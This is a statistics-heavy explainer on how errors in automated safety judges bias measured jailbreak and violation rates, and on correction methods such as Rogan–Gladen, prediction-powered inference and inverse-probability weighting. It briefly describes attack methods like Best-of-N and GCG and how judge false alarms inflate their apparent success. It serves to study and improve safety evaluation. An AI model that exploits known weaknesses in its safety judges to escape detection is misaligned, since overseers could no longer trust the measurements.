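Even a very high specificity can leave an effect biased when the outcome is rare. With 99% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, Moore and colleagues get an observed ratio of 1.98 for true rates of 10% and 5%, but 1.83 for true rates of 1% and 0.5%. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* reports a similar pattern in simulated comparisons of vaccinated and unvaccinated people. Errors in sensitivity alone, equal in both groups, barely biased the estimated effect, but a specificity of 99% biased it noticeably in every scenario.

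False alarms are even more damaging when an attack makes repeated attempts. If a model never breaks the rule and the scorer's errors are independent, a scorer with 95% specificity will flag at least one of 50 harmless responses to a prompt 92% of the time. With 99.9% specificity and the 392 tries that one jailbreak method used, the probability is still 32%. An attack can therefore look more successful just because it makes more attempts, each of which could be a false alarm.

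*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited five attack methods on four open-weight models and found that one of them, Best-of-N, benefited disproportionately from false alarms. Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request and keeps the response that a judge rates as most harmful. Human annotators labelled 6,642 responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, and by the paper's counts they considered only 1,437 of them harmful. That is 22%, although the paper prints 78% beside the number. If the counts are right, nearly four in five flags were false alarms.

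The audit also tested four other judges, which were on average only slightly better than a coin flip. That result is weak evidence of their accuracy in ordinary use, because the sample left out every response that the first judge had passed, including most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. For the same reason, the audit can't be used to estimate the sensitivity and specificity in the formula.

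### Differential errors can reverse the effect

When the scorer's error rates differ between the versions, the expected difference in flagged rates is

$$f_B-f_A=J_A(\theta_B-\theta_A)+(Se_B-Se_A)\,\theta_B-(Sp_B-Sp_A)(1-\theta_B).$$

The first term is the true effect, shrunk as before. The other two terms come from the scorer alone and would be there even if the versions were equally safe. The gap in sensitivity counts only on violations, which are 4.5% of B's responses, while the gap in specificity counts on the other 95.5%. A 3-point fall in specificity therefore does about 21 times as much damage as a 3-point fall in sensitivity:

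| Scorer | Expected difference (points) | Typical 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | −2.0 | −3.65 to −0.35 |
| 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity on both | −1.7 | −3.8 to +0.4 |
| Sensitivity on B falls to 87% | −1.8 | −3.9 to +0.2 |
| Specificity on B falls to 92% | +1.2 | −1.0 to +3.3 |
| Specificity on B falls to 92%, ten times the prompts | +1.2 | +0.5 to +1.9 |

With a specificity of 92% on B, B looks worse even though it is safer, and the typical interval misses the true effect of −2. At the original sample size, the interval includes zero, so a cautious evaluator would at least hesitate. With ten times the prompts, the interval lies entirely above zero, and the evaluator would confidently report that B is more dangerous. A specificity gap of only 1.8 points is enough to hide the effect completely.

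A judge that is equally accurate on both versions can still create a false difference between them. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge with 80% accuracy gives two equally safe systems flagged rates of 46% and 60%, when the true rate for both is 50%. The judge must therefore have 76% sensitivity and 84% specificity on the first system, and 90% and 70% on the second. Youden's J is 0.6 for both, so comparing J would not reveal the problem either. At a true rate of 50%, a judge with 80% accuracy could produce any flagged rate from 30% to 70%, depending on how its mistakes divide between misses and false alarms.

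Chouldechova and colleagues also collect real cases. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that two kinds of judge often marked Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response as harmful, but rarely made such mistakes on other models. Jailbreaks that append nonsense characters may cause a similar problem, because they can lead a model to make up answers that judges mistake for successes. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each model and jailbreak method, which few studies do.

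### How real safety scorers behave

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automated evaluators on identical responses from two Llama models. For 1,040 of the responses, the attack was GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request, and the first author labelled all of these by hand. The human labels showed little difference between the models, with a success rate of 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. Six evaluators also put them within a point of each other. The other two disagreed about which model was more vulnerable:

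| Evaluator and model | Violations caught | False alarms | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, Llama-2 | 17 of 22 | 6 of 498 | 4.4% |
| HarmBench classifier, Llama-3 | 10 of 26 | 0 of 494 | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation, Llama-2 | 7 of 22 | 11 of 498 | 3.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation, Llama-3 | 6 of 26 | 34 of 494 | 7.7% |

OpenAI Moderation had a specificity of 97.8% on Llama-2 and 93.1% on Llama-3. This small gap produced enough extra false alarms to account for the whole 4.2-point difference in flagged rates. Nearly all of the false alarms on Llama-3 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The evaluator receives only the response, and it can flag a refusal just for mentioning a bomb. The gap remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

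The HarmBench classifier made most of its errors on misinformation, which accounted for 14 of the 16 Llama-3 violations it missed. Sensitivity is an average over all the violations a model commits, so it can differ between two models just because one commits more of the kind the scorer tends to miss.

Because one person produced all the human labels, Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point rather than the truth. Another annotator might label some responses differently, particularly parody and fake news, but would be very unlikely to count the 32 refusals as violations. Their second attack, which disables refusal inside the model, beat GCG under every evaluator, by between 58 and 91 points. The choice of scorer changed the size of the gap, but the consistent direction gives some reassurance about large effects.

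The wording of the judge's instructions can also change the measured harmful rate. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected responses from six models to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them under 12 sets of instructions that all defined harm the same way. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 percentage points (95% interval 20.4 to 28.7). Rewording the instructions without changing their structure shifted harmful rates by up to 20.1 points.

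The measured difference between two models can depend on the wording of the scorer's instructions, even when both models are scored with the same wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6's own responses were scored as harmful 1.6 percentage points more often than GPT-4.1's under one wording and 16.7 points more often under another. Stricter wording mostly reclassifies borderline responses, and GPT-4.1 apparently produced few of them, since its rate never changed by more than 2.1 points.

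Copyright requests, a quarter of the set, caused most of the variation between wordings. Their harmful rate moved by 39.6 points, while no other category's moved by more than 5.4. It would therefore be wrong to expect a 24-point swing in a test about weapons or hacking. Zhang had no human labels, so we can't tell from the study which wording was most accurate.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had LLM judges score records of AI agents at work against a written safety policy. They then reworded the policy, and three annotators confirmed that each new version meant the same thing. To measure noise, they also reran the judges on the unchanged policy, and the verdicts differed between reruns 0.7% to 6.8% of the time, even at zero temperature. Moving the policy's exceptions to the front flipped 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts beyond this noise. The paper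 gives that as the maximum, though its results include 10.4% for Gemini 3 Flash after a change of sentence structure.

The judges did respond to the policy's meaning. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts flipped, almost all from unsafe to safe. When the policy was reworded but kept its meaning, the strongest judge they tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, flipped no more often than when the policy was unchanged, which suggests that better models may largely solve this problem. They still call this judge fragile because 31% of its flips occurred on clear-cut cases, which seems harsh given that rewording added no flips.

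A judge could flip 9% of its verdicts without changing the flagged rate, if as many verdicts changed from flagged to unflagged as the reverse. Flips distort an effect only if they change the two versions' flagged rates by different amounts. Weng and colleagues did not test whether they do.

A comparison in Burnat and Davidson (2026), *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, weakened under a second judge. The paper tests whether models respond differently to the same prompt when it is presented as part of a safety evaluation rather than as a live user's request. When a Qwen model judged the responses, OLMo-3-Instruct gave harmful answers less often in the evaluation setting, and three of the four other instruction-tuned models differed significantly from it in how they reacted to that setting. When Llama-Guard-3-8B rescored the same responses, only one of the four still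 differed significantly from it.

The estimates kept their direction but fell to about a third of their former size or less. They also lost significance, which alone would be weak evidence because the pilot had only 20 items. A noisier scorer could cause this shrinkage, but the judges also seem to have measured different things. Their agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.42 down to −0.24, which is worse than chance. The Qwen judge flagged general explanations of topics such as lock-picking, which Llama-Guard passed, and Llama-Guard flagged refusals that named the harmful topic. Neither judge's sensitivity or specificity is defined until someone decides which of these responses count as violations.

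Differential error can arise easily. In the study, about half of OLMo-3-Instruct's outputs on the harmful items were empty, and Llama-Guard initially marked 45% of empty responses as unsafe, apparently because of the user's request. Burnat and Davidson relabelled these as safe. Without this correction, the false alarms could have added more than 20 points to OLMo-3-Instruct's harmful rate on those items, and far less to the rate of a model that seldom returned an empty response.

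### When a classifier sorts the prompts

Evaluators may also use a classifier to sort logged prompts into categories before adjusting for the prompt mix. The classifier's mistakes leave some of the confounding in place, even if the scorer labels every response correctly.

Suppose that in the running example the classifier puts 30% of adversarial prompts in the plain category and makes no other mistakes. The response labels are perfect, and the violations match the true rates:

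| Category according to the classifier | Version A | Version B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 48 of 1,860 (2.6%) | 48 of 1,440 (3.3%) | +0.75 points |
| Adversarial | 28 of 140 (20%) | 84 of 560 (15%) | −5 points |

B now looks worse on plain prompts, although it is really better on them. The "plain" category contains 60 adversarial prompts for A and 240 for B, because B received four times as many to begin with. The classifier also changes the apparent target mix from 75/25 to 82.5/17.5. The standardised effect is

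$$0.825\times0.75+0.175\times(-5)\approx-0.25\text{ points},$$

with a 95% interval from about −1.9 to +1.3, which just misses the true −2. If the evaluator knew the correct 75/25 mix and used that, the estimate would still be only about −0.7.

The crude difference was +2.8 points, so the adjustment has helped, but about a third of the confounding remains. Epidemiologists call this residual confounding. *Considerations related to vaping as a possible gateway into cigarette smoking*, a review of a public health debate, cites a warning that misclassifying as few as 10% of cases can prevent adequate control of confounding. In the running example, a 10% error rate would give an estimate of −1.4 points, which misses nearly a third of the effect.

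The 30% here is an assumption. Evaluators can measure the real figure by having people categorise a random sample of prompts from each log. They should calculate it separately for each log, because attackers may have adopted a new style of jailbreak by the time B was released, and an older classifier could miss more of those prompts. They should also give the classifier only the prompt, or it may label a prompt adversarial because the model refused it.

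Replaying the same prompts through both versions removes this source of bias because each version receives the same misclassified prompts. The misclassifications can still distort the results for individual categories, but they can't bias the overall comparison.

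## Correcting a measured rate with human labels

In the running example, the scorer flags 10.5% of version A's responses on the target mix, but only 6.5% break the rule. An evaluator with some human labels can estimate how often the scorer errs and correct the measured rate. Several formulas do this under different assumptions about which responses people labelled, and some give a wider interval than the human labels alone would. They are all easiest to follow for one version at a time.

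### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

The flagged rate is a straight-line function of the violation rate, $f=(1-Sp)+J\theta$. Solving this for $\theta$ gives an estimator that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat f-(1-\widehat{Sp})}{\hat J},\qquad \hat J=\widehat{Se}+\widehat{Sp}-1.$$

The numerator subtracts the false alarm rate the scorer would have on a perfectly safe model, and dividing by $\hat J$ reverses the shrinkage. For version A, this gives (10.525% − 5%)/0.85 = 6.5%.

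The flagged rate, the specificity and the sensitivity are all estimates, and the error in each one feeds into the result. The delta method combines them. The evaluator works out how far $\hat\theta$ moves when one input changes slightly, squares that number, multiplies it by the input's variance and adds up the three products. A small change in the flagged rate moves $\hat\theta$ by $1/J$ times as much, a change in specificity by $(1-\theta)/J$, and a change in sensitivity by $-\theta/J$. If the calibration set is separate from the scored responses, the variance is therefore

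$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\operatorname{Var}(\hat f)+(1-\theta)^2\,\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0}+\theta^2\,\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}\right],$$

where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of non-violations and violations that people have labelled. The factor $1/J^2$ multiplies everything. It is 1.4 for the scorer in the running example, but 25 for a scorer with 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity.

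Suppose people have labelled 100 violations, of which the scorer caught 90, and 400 non-violations, of which it passed 380. A's log gives a flagged rate of 6.7% on plain prompts and 22% on adversarial ones. Standardised to the target mix, that is 10.5% with a standard error of 0.86 points. The variance of the corrected rate is then:

| Source of uncertainty | Adds to variance (squared points) |
|---|---|
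| Flagged rate, from 2,000 scored responses | 1.01 |
| Specificity, from 400 labelled non-violations | 1.44 |
| Sensitivity, from 100 labelled violations | 0.05 |
| Total | 2.50 |

The standard error is √2.50 = 1.58 points, and the 95% interval runs from 3.4% to 9.6%. A perfect scorer would have given an interval half as wide, from 5.0% to 8.0%. More than half the variance comes from specificity, because 93.5% of the responses are harmless. Scoring a million more responses would remove only the variance in the first row of the table, leaving an interval of about ±2.4 points.

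The formula can return impossible values. If the scorer had flagged only 4% of the responses, the estimate would be −1.2%. A negative estimate may be due to chance, or the scorer may raise fewer false alarms on the test data than it did on the calibration set. Lee and colleagues cut the interval off at 0% and 100%. Before applying the formula, they also add one success and one failure to the counts behind sensitivity and specificity, and about two of each to the count behind the flagged rate. If the scorer had caught all 100 labelled violations, the adjusted count would be 101 out of 102, so the formula would no longer treat its sensitivity as exactly 100% with no uncertainty.

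### Coverage after the correction

To test the adjusted interval, Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Each simulated study had 1,000 scored responses and 200 human-labelled ones, half of them labelled positive. They ran 10,000 studies at each of 21 true rates from 0 to 100%. The 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, except near 75%, where this judge's false alarms and misses cancel out. The corrected interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every rate tested.

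An interval can have good coverage and still be too wide to be useful. For a true violation rate of 5%, the variance formula gives this design a standard error of 7.7 points, so the typical interval runs from zero to about 20%. If people had labelled 200 randomly chosen responses and the evaluator had used only those labels, the interval would have been about ±3 points.

Lee and colleagues also used real votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often people preferred each of six models to a random opponent. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and they used a random tenth of the human votes for calibration. Over 100 random splits, the corrected 95% intervals covered the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time and were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average.

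The correction had a mixed effect on the ranking of the six models. When Gemini 3 Flash was the judge, the raw scores never ranked all six correctly, and the corrected scores did in 37% of splits. When GPT-4.1 was the judge, the raw scores ranked all six correctly in 86% of splits, and the correction lowered that to 46%. Correcting a good judge with few labels can add more error from noise than it removes from bias. With a calibration set four times as large, the corrected scores gave the right ranking in 75% of splits and the raw scores in 61%.

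### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the average of the machine's labels and subtract the average error that they find on a human-labelled sample. Let $Y$ be the human label and $\hat Y$ the scorer's label, each 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. With $n$ responses that only the scorer has labelled and $m$ that people have labelled as well,

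$$\hat\theta_{PPI}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\hat Y_i-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m(\hat Y_j-Y_j),\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_{PPI})=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat Y)}{n}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat Y-Y)}{m}.$$

Suppose the scorer labels 2,500 of A's responses to prompts in the target mix, and people label a random 500 of them. The scorer flags 210 of the other 2,000, or 10.5%. In the random 500, people find 33 violations (6.6%). The scorer flags 30 of those and 23 harmless responses, a total of 53 (10.6%), so its rate is 4 points too high. Subtracting 4 points from 10.5% gives a PPI estimate of 6.5%.

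The correction is unbiased if the human-labelled responses are a random sample of the ones under evaluation. This holds even if the scorer makes more mistakes on some topics than on others, because a random sample reflects any pattern of mistakes on average. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name "difference estimator".

### PPI++ and the efficient estimator

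PPI trusts the scorer fully and then corrects it, which is a poor strategy when the scorer is noisy. *PPI++* (2023) introduces a weight $\lambda$ for how much the estimate relies on the scorer:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m Y_j+\lambda\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\hat Y_i-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\hat Y_j\right).$$

With $\lambda=0$ this is the human labels alone, and with $\lambda=1$ it is ordinary PPI. The bracket compares the flagged rate in the large sample with the flagged rate in the small one. If the small sample happened to contain more flagged responses than usual, it probably contained more violations than usual too, and the formula lowers the estimate accordingly. The bracket is zero on average, so any fixed $\lambda$ leaves the estimate unbiased. The weight that minimises the variance is

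$$\lambda^*=\frac{n}{n+m}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,\hat Y)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat Y)}.$$

For yes-or-no labels, the second fraction is the share of flagged responses that are violations minus the share of passed responses that are. In the running example these shares are 55.6% and 0.7%, so the fraction is 0.55 and $\lambda^*$ is 0.44. The estimate is then 6.6% + 0.44 × (10.5% − 10.6%), which is still 6.6% after rounding.

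*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* derives the smallest variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples, using the efficient influence function. The estimator that reaches it replaces each of the scorer's labels with the estimated probability of a violation given that label, $\hat\mu(\hat Y)$, and then corrects for any remaining error:

$$\hat\theta_{EIF}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat\mu(\hat Y_i)+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\bigl(Y_j-\hat\mu(\hat Y_j)\bigr),\qquad N=n+m.$$

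In the sample of 500, 30 of the 53 flagged responses and 3 of the 447 passed responses were violations, so a flag counts as 0.566 of a violation and a pass as 0.007. With yes-or-no labels, the second sum is exactly zero because $\hat\mu$ is an average of the same human labels. The estimator is then ordinary standardisation, with the scorer's verdict as the category. The paper proves that it has the same large-sample variance as PPI++ with the best $\lambda$, and as a joint maximum-likelihood fit of the violation rate, sensitivity and specificity.

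With 2,000 scored responses and another 500 that people label as well, the true rates in the running example give these standard errors:

| Method | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 human labels alone | 1.10 | ±2.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.43 | ±2.8 |
| PPI | 1.23 | ±2.4 |
| PPI++ or efficient estimator | 0.87 | ±1.7 |

Rogan–Gladen and PPI are both less precise here than using the human labels alone. Rogan–Gladen does worst because it uses the labels only to estimate the scorer's error rates, even though 33 violations in a random 500 is already a decent estimate of the violation rate. The efficient estimator uses the labels in both ways. Its variance equals that of an average of the Rogan–Gladen estimate and the human-labelled rate, weighted in proportion to their precision. In this example the human-labelled rate gets 63% of the weight.

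The paper's simulations gave the same order. They used 2,000 responses, judges with 60% to 80% sensitivity and specificity, and human labels for 1%, 5% or 10% of the responses. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, the intervals from PPI++ and the efficient estimator were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI's. When both were 60%, the Rogan–Gladen interval was about ten times as wide as those from PPI++ and the efficient estimator. It also tended to contain the true rate more often than it should when labels were scarce.

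On Arena votes about three pairs of models, with human labels for a random tenth of the 414 to 494 votes on each pair, the 90% intervals had these average widths:

| Method | Average width (points) |
|---|---|
| PPI++, efficient estimator, maximum likelihood | 27 to 30 |
| PPI | 35 to 44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 |

This comparison left out the simplest alternative, using the human votes alone. By the ordinary formula, the 41 to 49 votes would give a 90% interval only 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges seem to have saved no human effort on this task. The judges were weak, with a $J$ between 0.14 and 0.46.

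Many scorers return a rating or a probability instead of a yes or no. The efficient estimator handles these if $\hat\mu$ is a curve or a separate average for each rating. In simulations with three-level ratings, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* found that PPI, PPI++ and the efficient estimator all kept their coverage. The flexible versions of $\hat\mu$ gave the narrowest intervals when true quality did not rise evenly with the rating. If the human labels also have several grades, Rogan–Gladen extends to a table of how often the scorer gives each grade to items of each true grade. When Lee and colleagues tried this with six grades, the correction recovered the share in each grade fairly well, but the standard errors were two to five times those of the raw shares.

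### When a scorer helps at all

An evaluator who can afford $m$ human labels could skip the scorer and report the human-labelled rate, which has variance $\theta(1-\theta)/m$. Lee and colleagues work out when Rogan–Gladen does better. They give the scorer its best case, an unlimited supply of scored responses, so the variance of the flagged rate disappears. If the $m$ labels are a random sample, about $m\theta$ of them are violations and $m(1-\theta)$ are not. Suppose also that sensitivity and specificity both equal $q$. The variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate then simplifies to $q(1-q)/(mJ^2)$ with $J=2q-1$, and the scorer helps only if

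$$\frac{q(1-q)}{(2q-1)^2}\le\theta(1-\theta).$$

At a 5% violation rate, the right-hand side is 0.0475. Since $q(1-q)=(1-J^2)/4$, the condition becomes $1/J^2\le1+4\times0.0475=1.19$, so $J$ must be at least 0.917 and $q$ at least 0.958. The scorer therefore needs sensitivity and specificity of about 96% each before Rogan–Gladen beats the human labels alone, even with infinitely many scored responses.

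The requirement gets stricter as violations get rarer. The last column of this table gives the most that PPI++ can save with the scorer from the running example, which has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity:

| Violation rate | Sensitivity and specificity that Rogan–Gladen needs | Largest cut in variance from PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 72% |
| 20% | 89% | 67% |
| 10% | 93% | 56% |
| 5% | 96% | 41% |
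| 1% | 99% | 13% |

At a 5% violation rate, a scorer that catches only 60% of violations still passes Lee and colleagues' test if its specificity is about 99.5%. The scorer in the running example narrowly fails the test at A's rate of 6.5%.

Lee and colleagues placed seven judges on this scale. None passed at any win rate for Chatbot Arena comparisons involving the model Alpaca-13B, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1-mini did pass on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons, so whether a judge passes depends on the task as well as the judge. Both tests involved preferences rather than safety violations.

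With unlimited scored responses, PPI has lower variance than the human labels alone when $\hat Y-Y$ varies less than $Y$. For rare violations, this roughly means that the scorer is wrong less often than violations occur. At a 1% violation rate, the scorer in the running example is wrong on about 5% of responses, so PPI has nearly five times the variance of the human labels alone. A scorer that never flagged anything would do better, because PPI would then return the human-labelled rate.

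PPI++ avoids this problem by moving $\lambda$ towards zero when the scorer carries little information. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (Park, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) illustrates the same adjustment with a method that handles human labels one at a time and gradually favours whichever weight has given the strongest evidence so far that the failure rate is below a chosen limit. With a 10% failure rate and ten scored responses for each human label, the weight settled near 0.9 for a scorer that was right 99% of the time, 0.5 for one that was right 90% of the time, and 0 for one that was right 70% of the time. For the same scorers, the formula for $\lambda^*$ gives 0.83, 0.44 and 0.15. Park and colleagues' method controls the risk of a wrong "safe enough" verdict at any sample size, whereas PPI++ is guaranteed to be no worse than human labels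 alone only in large samples, because the evaluator has to estimate $\lambda$ too.

When violations are rare, even 100 human labels can be too few for PPI++. If the true rate is 1% and people label 100 random responses, there is a 37% chance that they find no violations. The estimated covariance is then zero, so $\lambda$ is zero, and PPI++ returns a rate of 0% with a standard error of 0. In that case, an exact interval on the human labels is safer, and it would extend to 3.6%.

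### What the human labels have to represent

The calibration set in the Rogan–Gladen calculation contained 100 violations in 500 responses, or 20%, when A's true rate is 6.5%. That does no harm to Rogan–Gladen, which needs only the scorer's behaviour on violations and on non-violations. PPI compares the labelled sample directly with the test data, so a different violation rate in the calibration set biases it by

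$$(1-J)(\theta_{cal}-\theta).$$

For the set with 20% violations, the bias is 0.15 × 13.5, or about 2 points, and PPI would report 8.5%. PPI++ with a $\lambda$ of 0.44 would report about 15%, because it gives more weight to the human-labelled rate, which is wrong for this purpose.

Lee and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation. They held the true rate in the test data at 50% and varied the rate in the calibration set from 25% to 75%, using their judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased, but the difference estimator behind PPI was biased, by 10 points at either end of that range according to the formula above. They give Rogan–Gladen's robustness to such shifts as the main reason to accept its wider intervals, since people often reuse one calibration set for many batches of test data. An evaluator who can have people label a random sample of the responses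 under test doesn't face that problem and should prefer PPI++.

Rogan–Gladen requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in the calibration set and the test data, but both change whenever the mix of easy and hard responses changes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore groups responses by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group.

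Suppose the scorer's specificity is 98% on plain prompts and 86% on adversarial ones, with 90% sensitivity on both. Averaged over A's log, where nine prompts in ten are plain, its specificity is 97%. On the target mix it is only about 95.4%. An evaluator who takes 97% from the log and applies it to the standardised flagged rate gets a violation rate of 8.2% when the truth is 6.5%. The remedy is to correct first and standardise afterwards. The flagged rates are 3.76% on plain prompts and 29.2% on adversarial ones, and the separate corrections give

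$$\frac{3.76\%-2\%}{0.88}=2\%,\qquad\frac{29.2\%-14\%}{0.76}=20\%,$$

which average to 6.5% on the target mix.

PPI++ also benefits from stratifying by category. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) fixes the number of human labels in each category in advance, gives each category its own $\lambda$, and averages the results, weighting each category by its share of the population. The paper shows that, for a rate, this never has a higher large-sample variance than ordinary PPI++. The gain is greatest when the scorer is much better on some categories than on others. Each category needs enough human labels to support its own correction, which limits how finely an evaluator can divide the data.

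### Choosing which responses people label

Random sampling wastes most of the annotators' time when violations are rare. In a random sample of 500 of A's responses, they read about 467 harmless ones to find 33 violations. If they read only the flagged responses, more than half are violations, but nobody sees the violations the scorer missed, as happened in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

Labelling some passed responses isn't enough if the evaluator forgets how they were chosen. Suppose the scorer flags 263 of 2,500 responses, and people label 250 of the flagged ones and 250 of the 2,237 that it passed. They would typically find these numbers:

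| | Violations | Not violations |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 139 | 111 |
| Passed | 2 | 248 |

The table gives a sensitivity of 139 out of 141, or 98.6%, and a specificity of 248 out of 359, or 69%. The true figures are 90% and 95%. Epidemiologists call this verification bias. The test result influenced who received the definitive check, so the checked cases don't represent the rest. With the table's estimates, Rogan–Gladen returns a violation rate of −30%.

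The evaluator can correct this by weighting each labelled response by the inverse of its chance of selection. A flagged response stands for 263/250 = 1.05 responses and a passed one for 2,237/250 = 8.95. The weighted count of violations is 139 × 1.05 + 2 × 8.95 = 164, or 6.6% of the 2,500 responses. The same weights give a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 95%. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) notes more generally that an estimate from selectively collected labels is biased and that inverse-probability weights remove the bias.

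This way of sampling also gives a much smaller standard error, 0.67 points, compared with 0.87 for PPI++ with 500 random labels and 1.10 for the random labels alone. Matching it with random labels alone would take about 1,340 of them. The gain comes from concentrating labels where the answer is in doubt. A flagged response is nearly equally likely to be harmful or harmless, so a human label is informative, while people will almost always agree that a passed response is harmless.

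*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* gives the general form, in which the chance of labelling can depend on the verdict and on the response itself:

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left[\hat m_i+\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\bigl(Y_i-\hat m_i\bigr)\right].$$

Here $\hat m_i$ is the predicted probability that response $i$ is a violation, $R_i$ is 1 if people labelled the response and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the evaluator chose it for labelling. This is the doubly robust estimator with "people labelled it" in place of "version B answered it". Because the evaluator sets $\pi_i$, the selection model is correct by design, and poor predictions reduce precision without causing bias. The design fails if annotators skip hard responses or pick interesting ones, because nobody then knows the real $\pi_i$.

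*Active Statistical Inference* (2024) sets the labelling probabilities from the scorer's own uncertainty about each response. The optimal $\pi_i$ is proportional to the typical size of the prediction error. In the running example, this means labelling flagged responses about six times as often as passed ones. The even split of 250 and 250 is close to this optimum and loses almost no precision.

Labelling too small a share of the passed responses can make the estimate unstable. If the evaluator labelled one passed response in 200, a single missed violation would count 200 times and raise the estimate by 8 points. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) traces the failures of uncertainty-based sampling to such extreme probabilities and avoids them by mixing in some uniform random sampling. The amount depends on how well the uncertainty scores match the actual errors. The theory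 behind *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) also requires labelling probabilities that stay away from zero.

Even with the sensible design, the estimate depends on very few missed violations. Human labelers would find about two on average among the 250 passed responses, and each adds 0.36 points to the estimated violation rate. In one study out of six they would find none, and the ordinary standard error would then be calculated as if the scorer missed no violations. An exact interval for zero out of 250 allows up to 1.5% of passed responses to be violations, which would add 1.3 points to the violation rate. If the scorer also reports a confidence score, the evaluator can reduce this problem by labeling more of the passed responses that the scorer nearly flagged.

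Online platforms face the same difficulty when measuring how many posts break their policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses a risk score only to choose which items to label, so a bad score makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. However, a language model does the labelling, which reintroduces scorer error. The paper recommends continued checks against human judgment because the language model's behaviour can drift when the model, the content or the policy changes.

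Lee and colleagues instead propose allocating the labelling budget by choosing how many true violations and true non-violations go into the calibration set. Their rule starts from a pilot of about ten of each and, for the running example, recommends about six non-violations per violation. Selecting by the true label doesn't cause verification bias, because sensitivity and specificity are defined within each true label. But the evaluator doesn't know a response's true label until someone has read it, so the rule suits people who already have labelled examples or can write new ones, provided the scorer has the same error rates on those examples as on the test data.

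If the responses are related, the evaluator should compute each variance by family, whichever sample people label. A calibration set collected from another model's responses needs a separate check, because the scorer may err differently on those responses.

### A scorer trained on the same labels

Angelopoulos and colleagues require a scorer that is independent of the human labels used to correct it. Evaluators can easily break this rule by fine-tuning a classifier on their labelled responses, putting some of those responses into the judge's prompt as examples, or trying several wordings of the judge's instructions and keeping the one whose scores best match the human labels. The scorer will then look more accurate on those responses than it is on new ones.

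In the extreme case, a team adjusts its scorer until it matches all 500 human labels. PPI then has no errors to correct, so it returns the raw flagged rate. If the scorer still has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on new responses, the team will report about 10.5%, with an interval from 9.2% to 11.9%, for a model whose true rate is 6.5%. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calls this label leakage.

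One cure is to split the human labels, using 250 to build the scorer and 250 to correct it. That is simple and valid, but each half does only one job. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses every label for both through cross-fitting, with the labelled responses in $K$ groups. With $f^{(k)}$ for the scorer trained on every group except $k$, and $k(j)$ for the group that contains response $j$, the estimate is

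$$\hat\theta=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f^{(k)}(X_i)-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\Bigl(f^{(k(j))}(X_j)-Y_j\Bigr).$$

The first term averages all $K$ scorers over the responses without human labels. The second term scores each labelled response only with the scorer that was not trained on it, so that training does not bias the measured errors. *MEC* (2026) gives 5 or 10 as the usual number of groups. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the usual large-sample variance formula for PPI++ still applies if the $K$ scorers end up making nearly the same predictions. Rewordings of one jailbreak should again stay in the same group.

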